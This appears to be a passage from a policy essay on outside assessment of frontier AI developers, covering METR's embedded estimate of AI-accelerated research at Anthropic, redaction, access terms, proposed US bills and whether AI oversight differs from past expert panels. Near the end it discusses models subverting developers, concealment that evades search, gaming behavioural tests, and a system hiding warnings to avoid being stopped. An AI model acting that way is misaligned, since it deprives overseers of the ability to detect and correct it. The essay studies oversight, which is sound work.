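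METR's next project is the best example so far of what access can do. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

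The assessors estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main measurement, an index combining many benchmarks, showed a 1.9-fold rise in the rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rise was 1.4-fold when models from all developers were included. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. This is better practice than that of most committees in the record, because the assessors gave a central figure, a range and a reason why the figure might be wrong.

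METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, but a company would also give it to protect its commercial lead or avoid embarrassment. METR could publish its conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence that were missing. Outsiders could also read the conclusions of JASON's study of nuclear testing without seeing the weapons data, but they did not get a table of the missing evidence.

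The public still learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In a report published in August, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version the company put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it left out the doubt expressed in the private version, much as Sencer's memorandum left out the vaccine committee's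 doubts in 1976, though in the opposite direction.

Some of OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but that may be all the public learns of an employee's warning. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, yet one of Apollo's arguments for embedding assessors was that some of the worst risks may arise from internal use, long before release. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than no one seeing them, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

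A reviewer with clearance and no ties to either side could read the unredacted version and report whether the conclusions follow from it. The National Academies use anonymous reviewers in a similar way. The published terms do not show that either company has agreed to such a review.

### Does anyone have to answer?

Governments met in Paris less than two weeks after the first International AI Safety Report came out. About 60 countries signed a declaration there that barely mentioned the report's warnings, and the United States and Britain did not sign. Governments were not required to respond to the report, and they are not required to respond to the UN panel either.

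Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political pressure. A panel can lose its authority by leaning too far towards either. Governments could be required to reply to a panel without having to follow its advice. US agencies already have to tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about each recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and they remain free to reject it.

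The EU panel's alerts come closest to that for AI, since they go to an office with power over the developer. Nobody knows yet how the Commission will treat them. The FDA is also free to ignore its committees but usually follows their advice, so the lack of a binding duty is less of a worry than whether the Commission will explain its decisions not to act.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's staff started work inside the companies, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. There are some early signs of influence. After METR's criticism in the spring, Anthropic prepared changes to its risk report. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations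 about future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the timing alone doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

### How old the evidence is

The first International AI Safety Report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, had to add a note about o3 at the front. The report came out 55 days after its evidence cutoff, which would be extraordinarily quick for a National Academies panel but was still too slow for the main text to cover o3.

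The EU took longer to appoint its panel. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited candidates in June 2025, and the members took office almost a year later. By then the law's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied for ten months. The appointments came two months before the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, so the delay probably deprived it of advice without affecting enforcement.

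Embedded assessors can be faster. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its staff finished work there. But its review of the August risk report appeared nearly four months after 15 July, the date of the models in question. A warning that models may have crossed a threshold is of limited use once newer ones have replaced them. The UN panel also managed to release its brief on the Hugging Face breach within the same summer, by leaving it unedited.

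A panel that revises its estimates often will sometimes revise them in the wrong direction, as the ozone panels found when theirs went from 7.5 per cent to 16.5 and back. This matters less if the panel has published a probability, because a move from 10 per cent to 15 and back to 12 looks like ordinary learning, while a move from "unlikely" to "serious" and back looks like confusion.

### What Congress might create

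*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares the three main proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, roughly as the FDA does for drugs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions do to other people. Officials could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

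Government evaluators would remove the weakness Gyges complains of, because a company could not dismiss them, but they would have other weaknesses. The government can dismiss its own experts, as it did with the members of the vaccine advisory committee in 2025, and a regulator that depends on the industry for its staff may come to share the industry's views. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to start. If the UN panel's doubling time is right, AI could by then complete tasks 6 to 23 times as long as it could when the bill passed.

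Anthropic has been circulating a weaker bill. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would find that test hard to apply in the cases that matter most here, where experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe and have no agreed way to measure it.

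### Why AI may be different

All of this assumes that committees on AI can learn from committees on gene splicing, cattle disease and ozone. There are good reasons to doubt that, most obviously speed. The ozone panels had eight years to correct themselves before the hole appeared. METR's assessors spent eleven weeks on a question whose answer, by their own estimate, was changing twice as fast as it had a year earlier. But some of the earlier cases also moved fast. Covid-19 infections in Britain were doubling about every three days in March 2020. Poor data and the search for a perfect moment to act hurt SAGE then, and AI panels can prepare for both problems by agreeing in advance which measurements would change their advice.

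Rivalry between states is a harder objection. American scientists could pause their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 because every laboratory that mattered belonged to a small community. Chinese and American AI companies share no such community, and each government can argue that caution would hand the lead to the other. Rivalry did not prevent a sound judgment on nuclear testing in 1995, but by then seismologists could detect most explosions from other continents. Nobody has a comparable way to detect an AI training run, although the largest data centres are hard to hide. Under the cost-loss rule, rivalry raises the cost of a precaution without changing the hazard. It may therefore justify rejecting a panel's recommendation, but it is a poor reason to ignore the panel's judgment of the risk.

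There is also no agreed test of harm. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about auditing and verifying safety before anyone knows how to measure it. Companies publish their models' scores on behavioural tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. In the ozone debate, by contrast, chemists could at least agree on what an instrument in Antarctica had recorded.

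Apollo's partial answer is to test narrow claims that a single case can refute. One of its four claims about OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If the assessors search a million records and find no attempt, the rule of three puts the true rate at no more than about 3 in a million, which would still allow 3,000 attempts over a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the search would recognise an attempt, which is doubtful when the search is for concealment. Finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be in a search for a drug's side effects.

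The last reason is that some of the feared outcomes cannot be undone. After every committee mistake in the record, people could still hold an inquiry. They learned from leaded petrol and mad cow disease because they could count the victims and change the rules, which nobody could do after a permanent loss of control over AI.

The cost-loss rule still applies, but its result depends heavily on the probability. Suppose a precaution costs a thousandth of what a catastrophe would. If it removed the danger entirely, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.1 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, so both groups should favour the precaution. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and only the experts should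 favour it. A precaution's effectiveness can therefore matter as much as the size of the danger, but panels on AI have so far written much more about the danger.

Large accidents have sometimes had smaller forerunners, which gives some hope for the learning approach. Rasmussen's critics pointed to small leaks and operator error six months before both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The Hugging Face breach may be another forerunner, and in response both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The experts most afraid of AI doubt that such warnings will continue, because a more capable system that wanted to avoid being stopped would have good reason not to give any.
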